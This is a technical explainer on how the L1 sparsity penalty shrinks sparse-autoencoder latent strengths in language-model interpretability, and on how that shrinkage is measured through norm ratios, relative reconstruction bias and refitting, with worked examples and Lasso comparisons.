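# How sparsity penalties distort sparse autoencoders and mislead measurements of their faithfulness

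## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, train SAEs because the raw numbers inside a language model are hard to read, while the learned directions often have a recognisable meaning, such as "text in Arabic script". The language-model SAEs of 2023 kept their sums short with the L1 penalty, a term added to the training loss. This penalty distorts the result, and later methods for keeping the sums short introduce other distortions. How much these distortions matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from an SAE, and "faithful" can mean several things.

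### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of n numbers for each token, called the activation, x. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer model in which x held 512 numbers, one for each neuron. Reading such a list one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to many unrelated things. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

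The usual alternative is to read directions. A direction is a fixed pattern across all n numbers, and a feature is a property that the model itself represents. The working assumption is that each feature has its own direction. When the feature is present, x contains a multiple of that direction, and the multiple is larger when the feature is stronger. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) treats the assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, such as features that spread over several interacting subspaces.

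A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Features whose directions overlap interfere with one another, so when one is present, readings along the others' directions are also slightly off zero. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged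 as a pentagon.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example of why sparsity helps. Two on-off features share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The first feature is read as present when h is positive, and the second when h is negative. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each is present independently on 1% of inputs, both are present on about one input in ten thousand. This method accounts for about 99% of the variance of each feature, whereas no purely linear method accounts for more than half.

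It is less certain that large language models work like this than the toy models may suggest. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis, because neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If superposition holds, x is a sum of a few directions out of a very large number, and nobody knows in advance which directions those are or how much of each a given x contains. An SAE learns to estimate both. Its encoder turns x into a list of M strengths:

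f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Its decoder turns the strengths back into an activation:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are matrices of learned weights, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the M units is called a latent. Latent i has an activation strength f_i, and its decoder direction d_i is column i of W_dec, so the second equation can be written as x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i. The decoder directions form the dictionary. M is usually much larger than n. Bricken and colleagues, for example, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 512-number activations. Much of the literature also calls latents "features", but it is safer to use separate terms because latents are part of the SAE, features are part of the model, and a latent may or may not capture a feature.

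Training runs through a great many activations (8 billion in that study) and adjusts the weights to lower the loss:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and the SAE's reconstruction of it. Its average over many activations is the reconstruction error, or MSE. The second term is the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the latents' strengths, where the experimenter picks λ. Without the penalty, a large dictionary could copy x exactly without explaining it, by using two latents per neuron, one for positive values and one for negative. About n latents would then be active on every token.

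Published versions of these formulas vary slightly. Bricken and colleagues subtract b_dec from x before encoding, which is equivalent to choosing a different b_enc. They also average the squared error over the n numbers, while others sum it, so readers should check which convention each paper uses before comparing values of λ.

### Why L1, and why the directions have a fixed length

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of latents active on a token, small, and papers report it as an average over tokens. Gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot lower L0 directly, because it changes each weight according to how a tiny change in that weight would affect the loss. If a latent's strength falls from 2.0 to 1.9, the number of active latents stays the same. That number changes only when a strength reaches zero, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot use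 it to adjust the weights. The L1 penalty uses the sum of strengths instead, which has a slope of 1 wherever a latent is active. The penalty therefore pushes each active latent's strength towards zero with a constant force of λ, and latents that contribute little to the reconstruction reach zero.

L1 is an imperfect substitute for L0. Strengths of (4, 0, 0) have an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 4, while strengths of (1, 1, 1) have an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 3. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the second list, even though it is less sparse. The penalty also falls whenever an active latent gets weaker, even if no latent switches off. This causes shrinkage, the systematic underestimation of active latents' strengths.

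Because the penalty depends on strength, training can also lower it without making the latents sparser. Dividing a latent's strength by ten and multiplying its decoder direction by ten leaves the product f_i d_i unchanged. The reconstruction and the set of active latents stay the same, but that latent adds only a tenth as much to the penalty. Training could keep rescaling this way until the penalty was close to zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) follows Bricken and colleagues in preventing this by holding every decoder direction at length one. This also makes strengths comparable across latents, because f_i is then the length of latent i's contribution to x̂.

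### A worked example

Take activations of two numbers and a dictionary of three latents, with decoder directions of length one at 120° to each other:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let the rows of W_enc be these same three directions, although in trained SAEs the encoder rows and decoder directions usually differ. Let both offsets be zero and λ = 0.1. Suppose also that the dictionary is exactly right, meaning that the model has three features and these are their directions.

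If only the first feature is present, at strength 2, then x = (2, 0). Multiplying x by each encoder row gives 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so f = (2, 0, 0), and the decoder returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which is x. L0 is 1 and the squared error is 0, so the loss is just the penalty, 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

Adding the second feature at strength 1 makes the activation 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), and the encoder rows give 1.5, 0 and −1.5. So f = (1.5, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.5, 0). The squared error is 0.75 and the loss is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90. The SAE misses the second feature and understates the first because d₁ and d₂ overlap, which lowers the first reading by 0.5 and the second by 1. The L1 penalty didn't cause these errors, since no training took place.

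An exhaustive search over combinations would have found the right answer, (2, 1, 0). Bricken and colleagues still prefer a one-step encoder, for two reasons. Exact search is intractable at scale. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model can't access, because a layer of the model is about as simple as an SAE's encoder. The second reason concerns faithfulness, since it rests on the assumption that an SAE should find only what the model can use, even if more is mathematically present in x.

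### Three senses of faithfulness

In the simplest sense, an SAE is faithful if x̂ is close to x. Reconstruction error measures this, and computing it requires only saved activations.

In another sense, an SAE is faithful if the model behaves the same with x̂ in place of x. Researchers test this by splicing, which means running the model on ordinary text, replacing the activation at the SAE's layer with the reconstruction, and computing the remaining layers from it. The resulting rise in next-token prediction loss is the downstream loss, which papers often rescale to a percentage called "loss recovered". For the 4,096-latent SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the rise was 21% of what deleting the layer's activations would have caused.

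In the most demanding sense, an SAE is faithful if its latents correspond to features that the model uses. Researchers test this one latent at a time. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When they ablated the latent by setting it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. They also steered the model by holding latents at a high value, and it generated text that fitted the latents' interpretations. These interventions matter because an SAE is trained only on activations, so a latent could track a pattern in the text that the rest of the model ignores. Looking at where the latent is active would not reveal this.

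An SAE can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. Reconstruction error weighs all directions equally, but the later layers of a model generally do not. In the worked example, the error on the second activation was (0, 0.87), entirely in the second number. If later layers read only the first number, splicing in x̂ leaves the model's behaviour unchanged despite the poor reconstruction. If they read only the second, the same squared error destroys all the information they use.

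Good reconstruction and intact behaviour together also don't show that the latents are features. In *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token. It could hold a separate latent for every activation the model ever produces. Its reconstruction would be perfect, so splicing it in would change nothing, and its L0 could not be lower. But its dictionary would be a lookup table, from which a reader would learn nothing about how the model represents anything. Conversely, the Arabic-script latent did well in its tests even though its SAE failed to preserve a fifth of the layer's contribution.

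Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions. They define six levels of claim about a feature, and a claim at one level does not necessarily imply the claims below it. Success in splicing counts as "functional substitution". The question about latents involves at least two other levels. Identification means that the SAE has found the model's own directions. Causal deployment means that intervening on the feature changes behaviour by the route that the researcher claims. Identification is harder to check, because anyone with access to the model can intervene on it, but no one has a list of a language model's true features to compare a dictionary with. Mechanistic faithfulness is a higher level than both, and requires an account in terms of features that correctly predicts what the model would do in situations not used to fit the account.

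### Safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice dates from the British nuclear industry of 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

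Someone arguing that a model is safe might cite an SAE because behavioural tests have limits. As Barez and colleagues point out, these tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, and a model's outputs may not reveal an intention to deceive. Evidence from inside the model might help with both problems. The most ambitious version is "enumerative safety", in which a complete, readable list of a model's features would guarantee the absence of dangerous behaviour such as deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes this as a dream of the field. A more modest version monitors a single latent during use and raises an alarm when it becomes active.

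Enumerative safety needs an SAE that is faithful in every sense and has a complete dictionary, since a dangerous feature could lie in whatever the reconstruction leaves out. The alarm can work with a mediocre reconstruction, but it needs one latent that corresponds to the right feature and is active whenever that feature is present. An average over the whole dictionary cannot establish that.

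## Why does an L1 penalty make active features too small?

Weakening an active latent lowers the L1 penalty but raises the reconstruction error. A case with one feature shows exactly where the two balance.

### One feature

Suppose that an activation contains a single feature at strength g, so that x = g d, and that the SAE has a latent whose decoder direction is exactly d. If the latent's strength is a, the reconstruction is a d. Because d has length one, the loss on this activation is

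L(a) = (g − a)² + λa, with a ≥ 0

The slope of this curve is −2(g − a) + λ, which equals zero at a = g − λ/2. If g is below λ/2, that value is negative, which the ReLU rules out. The slope is then positive for every allowed a, so the lowest loss is at zero. Both cases fit in one formula:

a = max(g − λ/2, 0)

Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the example of g = 1 and λ = 1 in their paper on gated SAEs, where the best strength is 0.5. An exact reconstruction (a = 1) has no error but a penalty of 1. Halving the strength raises the error to 0.25 and lowers the penalty to 0.5, for a total of 0.75.

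A smaller λ reduces the shortfall but never removes it. Lowering a feature's strength by a small amount ε from its exact value adds ε² to the error and reduces the penalty by λε. With λ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the error rises by 0.0001 while the penalty falls by 0.01. Lowering the strength further keeps reducing the total loss until the shortfall reaches λ/2.

The optimal activation a does not depend on how often the feature occurs. On tokens without the feature, the latent is inactive and adds nothing to the loss. A feature present on a fraction p of tokens therefore contributes p × L(a) to the average loss, and the same a minimises this for any p.

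The shortfall depends on whether the loss sums or averages the squared error over the n numbers in x. It is λ/2 if the loss sums the error and nλ/2 if it averages. For n = 512 and λ = 0.002, the shortfall is 0.001 with the sum and about 0.5 with the average.

### Strong and weak features under the same penalty

The formula subtracts the same amount from every feature that survives. With λ = 1:

| True strength g | Best strength a | Share lost |
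|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

The ratios between feature strengths therefore change too. Features with strengths of 10 and 1 differ by a factor of 10 in the model but by a factor of 19 in the SAE. The squared error doesn't reflect this change, since it is 0.25 in each of the first five rows. The last row is the most worrying for someone who uses a single latent as an alarm, because the latent would stay at zero if a dangerous feature were only faintly present.

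A strong signal can vanish in the same way if it consists of many weak parts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, analyse an activation with two components. One is a stable cue along a single direction, such as the word "wait" in text where a model reasons step by step. The other has typical size b and is spread at random over m directions at right angles to the cue and to one another. The dictionary contains all of these directions exactly, and the strengths may be negative as well as positive. As m grows, the typical strength along each direction falls as b/√m, while the amount that the penalty subtracts stays at λ/2. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the spread-out component's squared size that survives is, on average, at most

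√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

If λ = 0.2, m = 900, and the cue and the spread-out component both have size 1, the cue falls to 0.9 and keeps 81% of its squared size. For the spread-out component, u is 3, so it keeps less than 0.3%. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation for their experiments, not as a model of a trained SAE, but it shows that even a perfect dictionary doesn't prevent this loss.

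### Two features at once

Real activations usually contain several features, whose directions overlap. Let x = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂, where both directions have length one and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ. Write s₁ = g₁ − a₁ and s₂ = g₂ − a₂ for the two shortfalls. The loss is then

L = s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂ + λ(g₁ − s₁) + λ(g₂ − s₂)

Assume that both latents stay active. At the minimum the slope with respect to each shortfall is zero, which gives

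2s₁ + 2ρs₂ = λ
2s₂ + 2ρs₁ = λ

Subtracting one equation from the other shows that s₁ = s₂, so each latent loses

λ / (2(1 + ρ))

The shortfall is λ/2 at ρ = 0, as before, and λ/3 at ρ = 0.5. With λ = 1 and true strengths of 2 and 1, the best strengths are 1.5 and 0.5 when the directions are at right angles, and about 1.67 and 0.67 when ρ = 0.5. Overlap reduces the shortfall because the two features' errors point partly the same way, so together they produce a larger reconstruction error than they would at right angles.

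Active latents shrink by more than λ/2 when their directions point partly away from each other. In the three-latent example of the previous section, ρ was −0.5 and λ was 0.1, so each active latent shrinks by 0.1. The loss is 0.30 at the true strengths, (2, 1, 0), but 0.29 at (1.9, 0.9, 0), so even an exhaustive search that minimised this loss would return the wrong strengths.

The assumption that both latents stay active fails when the weaker feature's strength is below λ/(2(1 + ρ)). For example, with λ = 1, ρ = 0.5 and strengths of 2 and 0.3, the second latent is inactive and the best value for the first is 2 + 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.65. The 0.5 × 0.3 term is the part of the second feature that the first latent now represents, which is a mild form of the merging discussed in a later section.

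For any number of active latents, the shortfalls are (λ/2)G⁻¹1, where G is the table of cosines between the active directions and 1 is a column of ones. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) gives the equivalent formula for regression, with λ in place of the λ/2 that follows from the loss used here. With three or more latents, the shortfalls can differ, and one can even be negative, meaning that latent becomes stronger. Suppose a middle direction has a cosine of 0.6 with each of two others, which are at right angles to each other. With λ = 1, the outer latents each lose about 0.71 and the middle one gains about 0.36, because it can partly replace both. The sum of the strengths still falls, as it always does under this formula.

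### The encoder's side

These calculations assume that every strength takes its best value on every input, but an SAE's encoder has to compute the strengths in a single step. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that an encoder made of one linear map and one nonlinearity cannot recover the right strengths for all sparse inputs, even where a slower method could. Because the formulas above describe only what the loss favours, they leave out the errors that a trained SAE's encoder adds.

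In the one-feature case, though, the encoder can reach the optimum exactly. An encoder row equal to d and a bias of −λ/2 give ReLU(g − λ/2), the formula derived above. The bias also determines when the latent activates, which creates a second way for shrinkage to occur.

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a latent whose input to the ReLU is high when its feature is present and low, but sometimes positive, when the feature is absent. These low positive inputs come from interference, and the ReLU passes them on as false positives. Lowering the bias pushes them below zero, but it also lowers the inputs by the same amount when the feature is present.

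The earlier paper on gated SAEs gives a similar toy case with numbers. Readings are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, and around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. If the latent switches on at 0, readings from inputs with the feature pass through unchanged, but the latent is also active on half of the inputs without it. Moving the switching point to 1 cuts that half to 16%, but a reading of 2 then comes out as 1. Doubling the output restores the 2, but a reading of 1.5 comes out as 1 and a reading of 2.5 as 3. No single multiplier corrects every reading, because a ReLU's output is the distance between the reading and the point at which the latent switches on.

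A penalty on the number of active latents would create the same conflict in a ReLU SAE, so this argument does not depend on L1. L1 penalizes weak false positives only lightly, since a latent that is wrongly active at 0.05 adds only 0.05λ to the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that ReLU SAEs therefore end up with a compromise, which would explain why latents with clear meanings at high strengths are often noisy near zero. They had not tested the toy case empirically. The JumpReLU activation, discussed later, removes the conflict by giving each latent a threshold separate from its bias.

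### The Lasso and its remedy

Statisticians knew about this problem long before SAEs were trained on language models. *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (Tibshirani, 1996) introduced a method for predicting an outcome using only a few of many variables. The method minimises the squared prediction error subject to a limit on the sum of the absolute coefficients, which is equivalent to an L1 penalty. Lasso stands for "least absolute shrinkage and selection operator", so shrinkage was part of the design. An SAE with a fixed dictionary can be treated as a new regression for every token, with the activation as the outcome, the decoder directions as the variables and the feature strengths as the coefficients.

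Tibshirani derived the same rule for uncorrelated variables, with the penalty subtracting a constant from the size of each coefficient and stopping at zero. He contrasted this with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and so multiplies each one by a constant factor, leaving none at exactly zero. He also showed that when two correlated variables have positive coefficients, both coefficients shrink by the same amount, which matches the two-feature result.

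His worked example used data on men about to have surgery for prostate cancer. The outcome was the logarithm of the level of prostate-specific antigen, and there were eight candidate variables. The Lasso kept three of them, the same three that a search for the best subset chose:

| Variable | Least squares, all eight | Best subset | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer volume (log) | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
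| Prostate weight (log) | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Seminal vesicle invasion | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

The two methods make the same selection, so the last two columns differ only in the sizes of the coefficients. The Lasso's coefficients are lower by 0.09, 0.15 and 0.12. The reduction is 14% for the largest coefficient and 60% for the smallest.

In statistics, shrinkage can make estimates from noisy data more accurate. The estimated coefficients vary a lot from sample to sample, and pulling them towards zero can reduce the error from this variation by more than the added bias increases it. In simulations by Hastie and colleagues, the Lasso generally predicted better than best-subset selection when the data were noisy, and worse when the signal was strong. SAEs probably don't benefit much from shrinkage, because the activations they reconstruct have no measurement error, although features missing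 from the dictionary can act like noise.

The standard remedy is to select variables with the Lasso, then re-estimate their coefficients with ordinary least squares, which has no penalty. Belloni and Chernozhukov (2010), in *Least squares after model selection in high-dimensional sparse models*, proved that the refitted estimates are less biased and converge on the true values at least as fast as the Lasso's. This holds even when the Lasso misses some relevant variables, because those tend to have small coefficients. Hastie and colleagues tested a compromise called the relaxed lasso, which takes an adjustable weighted average of the shrunken and refitted coefficients, and found that it performed best overall.

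The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) warns that a λ tuned for the Lasso's own predictions tends to work badly when the model is then refitted. This makes sense because the tuned value is a compromise between leaving out irrelevant variables and not shrinking the relevant ones too much, and refitting removes the need for that compromise.

An SAE learns its dictionary under the same penalty that shrinks the feature strengths, whereas the Lasso's variables are fixed in advance. Refitting an SAE's strengths therefore doesn't correct any distortion in the dictionary's directions.

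### Low readings without a penalty

Feature strengths can also come out too low for a reason unrelated to λ. When the variable used for prediction contains noise, the fitted slope tends to be too flat, an effect called regression dilution. This applies to an encoder because its reading of a feature also contains interference from other features.

Suppose that the reading is z = g + noise, where the noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent of g. Suppose also that the other latents already account for their own features, so that this latent only has to supply g. The multiplier m that makes mz closest to g in squared error is

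m = E[g²] / (E[g²] + σ²)

where E[g²] is the average of g² over all tokens, including those without the feature. Let the feature have strength 2 when present, and let σ² = 0.1. If it is present on 10% of tokens, E[g²] is 0.4 and m is 0.8, so the latent's average strength when the feature is present is 1.6. If it is present on only 1% of tokens, m drops to 0.29 and the average to 0.57. Dilution therefore hits rare features hardest, whereas the penalty's effect in the one-feature case did not depend on frequency. A ReLU that screens out some of the noise would change these numbers, but not the reason for the effect.

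Interference can also weaken recovered features more directly, on a single input. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which two interfering features with true strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a feature without interference keeps its full strength. A ReLU encoder would give these values for two features pointing in opposite directions, since 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

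An experiment on artificial data helps separate the penalty's effect from these other causes. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on the activations of a toy model that represents 32 features in eight dimensions. One SAE used an L1 penalty, and another was a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths on each input. Both had about four active latents per input. Bal then applied the statisticians' remedy, holding the set of active latents fixed and re-optimising their strengths for reconstruction alone. The L1 SAE's strengths rose by 22.5%, which closed 91% of its reconstruction gap, while the TopK SAE's strengths fell by 0.05%.

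The TopK SAE is a useful control because its encoder also reads features through interference. If dilution were the main cause, its strengths should have risen too. In this setting, the penalty accounts for nearly all of the average shortfall, although an average near zero could result from errors that cancel out across latents, and the toy model is far smaller than any language model.

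## How can shrinkage be measured?

Nobody knows the true strengths of a language model's features, so researchers have to estimate shrinkage from the activations and the SAE's reconstructions of them. This is difficult because a reconstruction can also be too small or inaccurate for other reasons.

### The norm ratio

The simplest measure is the length (norm) of the reconstruction x̂ divided by the length of the activation x. Smaller strengths make x̂ shorter, so a ratio below 1 looks like evidence of shrinkage. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) lists this ratio as a shrinkage metric. Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey, who drew attention to shrinkage in SAEs in 2024, also reported norm ratios, which the next section covers.

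The norm ratio can overstate shrinkage, because a reconstruction also gets shorter when it leaves something out. Suppose x = (3, 1), and the SAE has a latent for the first feature but none for the second. Its reconstruction is (3, 0), and the one active latent has the right strength. The squared length is 10 for x and 9 for x̂, so the norm ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95, even though the latent's activation hasn't shrunk.

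The same thing happens with any imperfect SAE. Call an SAE unbiased if no overall rescaling of its reconstructions would reduce their error. The error is then at right angles to the reconstruction on average, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

E‖x‖² = E‖x̂‖² + MSE

where E means the average over tokens. An unbiased SAE that leaves 10% of the squared norm unexplained therefore has a root-mean-square norm ratio of √0.9 ≈ 0.95. If it leaves 20% unexplained, the ratio is 0.89.

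Using a different norm doesn't help. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a "feature shrinkage ratio" that compares sums of absolute values instead of lengths. For the (3, 1) example, this ratio is 3/4, which is even further from the correct value of 1.

An average ratio can also hide reconstructions that are too large. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports an SAE, trained with a common recipe, whose reconstructions had 9.5 times the norm of the input on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations. On the remaining tokens, it reconstructed about as well as the paper's proposed design. Averaging over all tokens would mix this overshoot with any shrinkage elsewhere.

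### Relative reconstruction bias

In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure the error in scale separately from the rest of the error. They define the relative reconstruction bias, γ, as the number for which dividing every reconstruction by γ gives the lowest MSE. If γ is 0.9, the reconstructions are about 10% too small, and if γ is 1, no rescaling would improve them.

To derive a formula for it, let c = 1/γ and expand the error after rescaling:

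E‖c x̂ − x‖² = c² E‖x̂‖² − 2c E[x̂·x] + E‖x‖²

The slope with respect to c is zero when c = E[x̂·x] / E‖x̂‖², which gives

γ = E‖x̂‖² / E[x̂·x]

In the (3, 1) example, both the numerator and the denominator are 9, so γ is correctly 1. Training code rarely records E[x̂·x], but it equals (E‖x̂‖² + E‖x‖² − MSE) / 2, and those three quantities are easy to track.

The first version of the paper used an incorrect formula, which gave 0.58 instead of 0.5 for an SAE that halves every activation. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, pointed out the error, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues corrected the formula and their graphs. The two formulas agree when there is no shrinkage and differ little when γ is close to 1, so the paper's conclusions did not change.

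For example, if E‖x‖² = 1, E‖x̂‖² = 0.72 and the MSE is 0.12, then E[x̂·x] = (0.72 + 1 − 0.12) / 2 = 0.8 and γ = 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.9. The norm ratio is √0.72 ≈ 0.85, which overstates the shrinkage because whatever the SAE leaves out also lowers the ratio. Dividing every reconstruction by 0.9 lowers the MSE only from 0.12 to 0.111.

A uniform 10% shrinkage barely changes the MSE. Scaling all feature strengths by γ adds (1 − γ)² times the squared norm of the correctly scaled reconstruction, which is 1% of that squared norm for γ = 0.9 and 4% for γ = 0.8. An SAE can therefore have a respectable MSE even when its feature strengths are 20% too low.

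Shortfalls of that size do occur. The values below are for SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on the residual stream (the running total to which each layer adds its output) at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a Google language model. A later section explains the gated design.

| L1 SAE: L0 | γ | Gated SAE: L0 | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | 0.77 | 10.0 | 1.00 |
| 16.0 | 0.81 | 15.6 | 1.00 |
| 27.8 | 0.88 | 28.0 | 1.00 |
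| 46.4 | 0.87 | 67.3 | 1.01 |

Shrinkage is generally worse in the sparser L1 SAEs, as expected, because they were trained with a larger λ. It also varies between models. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues trained SAEs on two small models that predict moves in board games, and found γ of about 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello (*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, 2024). They suggest that the models or the data may explain the difference.

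Some values of γ make little sense as measures of shrinkage. One L1 SAE at layer 20 of Gemma-7B had a γ of 2.18, which would mean its reconstructions were more than twice the best size. Over 90% of its latents were dead, meaning they never became active. Dead latents aren't the only cause, because a gated SAE at layer 6 had a γ of 2.56 with 85% of its latents alive. Karvonen and colleagues also found γ unstable for SAEs with an L0 near zero. An SAE's γ is safer to interpret after checking that the SAE has trained properly.

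### What γ leaves out

Since γ is a single number for the whole SAE, strong features dominate it. Suppose half the tokens contain one feature at strength 10 and the other half contain another at strength 1. With λ = 1, the strengths that minimize the loss are 9.5 and 0.5. E‖x̂‖² is then 45.25 and E[x̂·x] is 47.75, so γ is 0.95 even though the weaker feature has lost half its strength. A feature that the penalty removes completely has no effect on γ, because it adds nothing to either average.

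The decoder offset b_dec can also hide shrinkage, because the L1 penalty does not apply to it and it typically captures much of the average activation. For example, if the offset has a squared norm of 3 and the features add an orthogonal part with a squared norm of 1, shrinking every feature by 20% gives γ = (3 + 0.64) / (3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.96. Subtracting the offset from both x and x̂ first gives the correct value of 0.8. This is one reason to record how the inputs were centred when comparing SAEs, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, recommends.

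A γ of 1 doesn't show that the strengths are right, either. In the previous section's example of regression dilution, noise in the encoder's reading lowered a latent's average strength from 2 to 1.6 when its feature was present. Both E‖x̂‖² and E[x̂·x] are 0.32 in that example, so γ is exactly 1. The latent already had the multiplier with the lowest squared error, so rescaling could not improve it. For the same reason, an SAE fully optimised for reconstruction alone should have a γ close to 1, whatever errors remain in individual strengths. A γ well below 1 is fairly good evidence that a penalty is having an effect.

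### Refitting the strengths

A more informative test finds the best strength for every active latent on every token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measure shrinkage with the method statisticians use to correct it in the Lasso. They hold the support (the set of active latents) and the decoder fixed and refit only the active strengths, keeping them nonnegative. If the penalty has shrunk the strengths, refitting should raise them on average.

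When Gao and colleagues refitted the activations, they rose on average in SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, where the adjustments were also smaller. Refitting noticeably improved the MSE and the model's next-token predictions for both designs, but it closed only part of the gap between them. The rest of the TopK SAEs' advantage must come from better decoder directions or a better choice of active latents, because refitting changes neither.

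Bal ran the same test in the toy experiment at the end of the previous section, where refitting closed 91% of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap". This result isn't directly comparable to Gao and colleagues' partial success because the two studies use "gap" differently. Gao and colleagues' gap is the difference in error between the ReLU and TopK SAEs. Bal's appears to be the L1 SAE's own reconstruction error, since his table lists the 91% as an improvement in MSE.

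Bal's result can be roughly converted to Gao and colleagues' scale. Before refitting, the average reconstruction loss over three training runs was 0.0143 for the L1 SAEs and 0.0106 for the TopK SAEs. A 91% reduction from refitting would bring the L1 loss to about 0.0013, well below the unrefitted TopK loss, so refitting more than closes the gap between the designs in the toy model. This is approximate because Bal measured the 91% on a separate batch of activations, but it suggests that refitting helps more in the toy model than in the language model, even with the same definition.

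In Bal's experiment, refitting also cut the TopK SAE's MSE by 65% but barely changed its average strength. Some strengths must have been too high and others too low, so that the errors nearly cancelled out in the average. The fall in MSE is therefore a poor measure of shrinkage, and reports should give the average change in strength instead.

Even that figure depends on the encoder having activated the right latents. In the worked example of the first section, the true strengths were (2, 1, 0) but the encoder returned (1.5, 0, 0). Refitting the one active latent leaves it at 1.5, because that is the best fit without the second latent. Refitting can also overshoot. In the previous section's example, with strengths of 2 and 0.3 and a cosine of 0.5, the penalty switched off the weaker latent and left the stronger at 1.65. Refitting raises the stronger latent to 2.15, above its true strength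 of 2, because it also accounts for part of the missing feature.

### The amortisation gap

Much of the error that refitting corrects in a TopK SAE comes from the encoder. For a given dictionary and activation, the best sparse code is a particular choice of active latents and their strengths. Finding it usually means solving a separate problem for each activation, but an SAE's encoder estimates it in one step. Statisticians call this amortised inference because the encoder learns to solve the problem once, during training, and then needs little computation for each new input. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible enough, and well enough trained, to return an optimal code for every activation.

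O'Neill and colleagues proved that a one-step encoder can't do this for all sparse inputs, and they also measured the effect. They generated artificial data from 16 features in eight dimensions, with three active at a time, and gave each method the true dictionary. They trained a standard encoder and a larger one with an extra hidden layer to minimise reconstruction error alone. After training, the correlation between estimated and true strengths was nearly 10% higher for the larger encoder. Shrinkage can't explain this difference, since neither encoder had an L1 penalty. Optimising the strengths separately for each input, starting from the standard encoder's estimates, gave the highest correlation.

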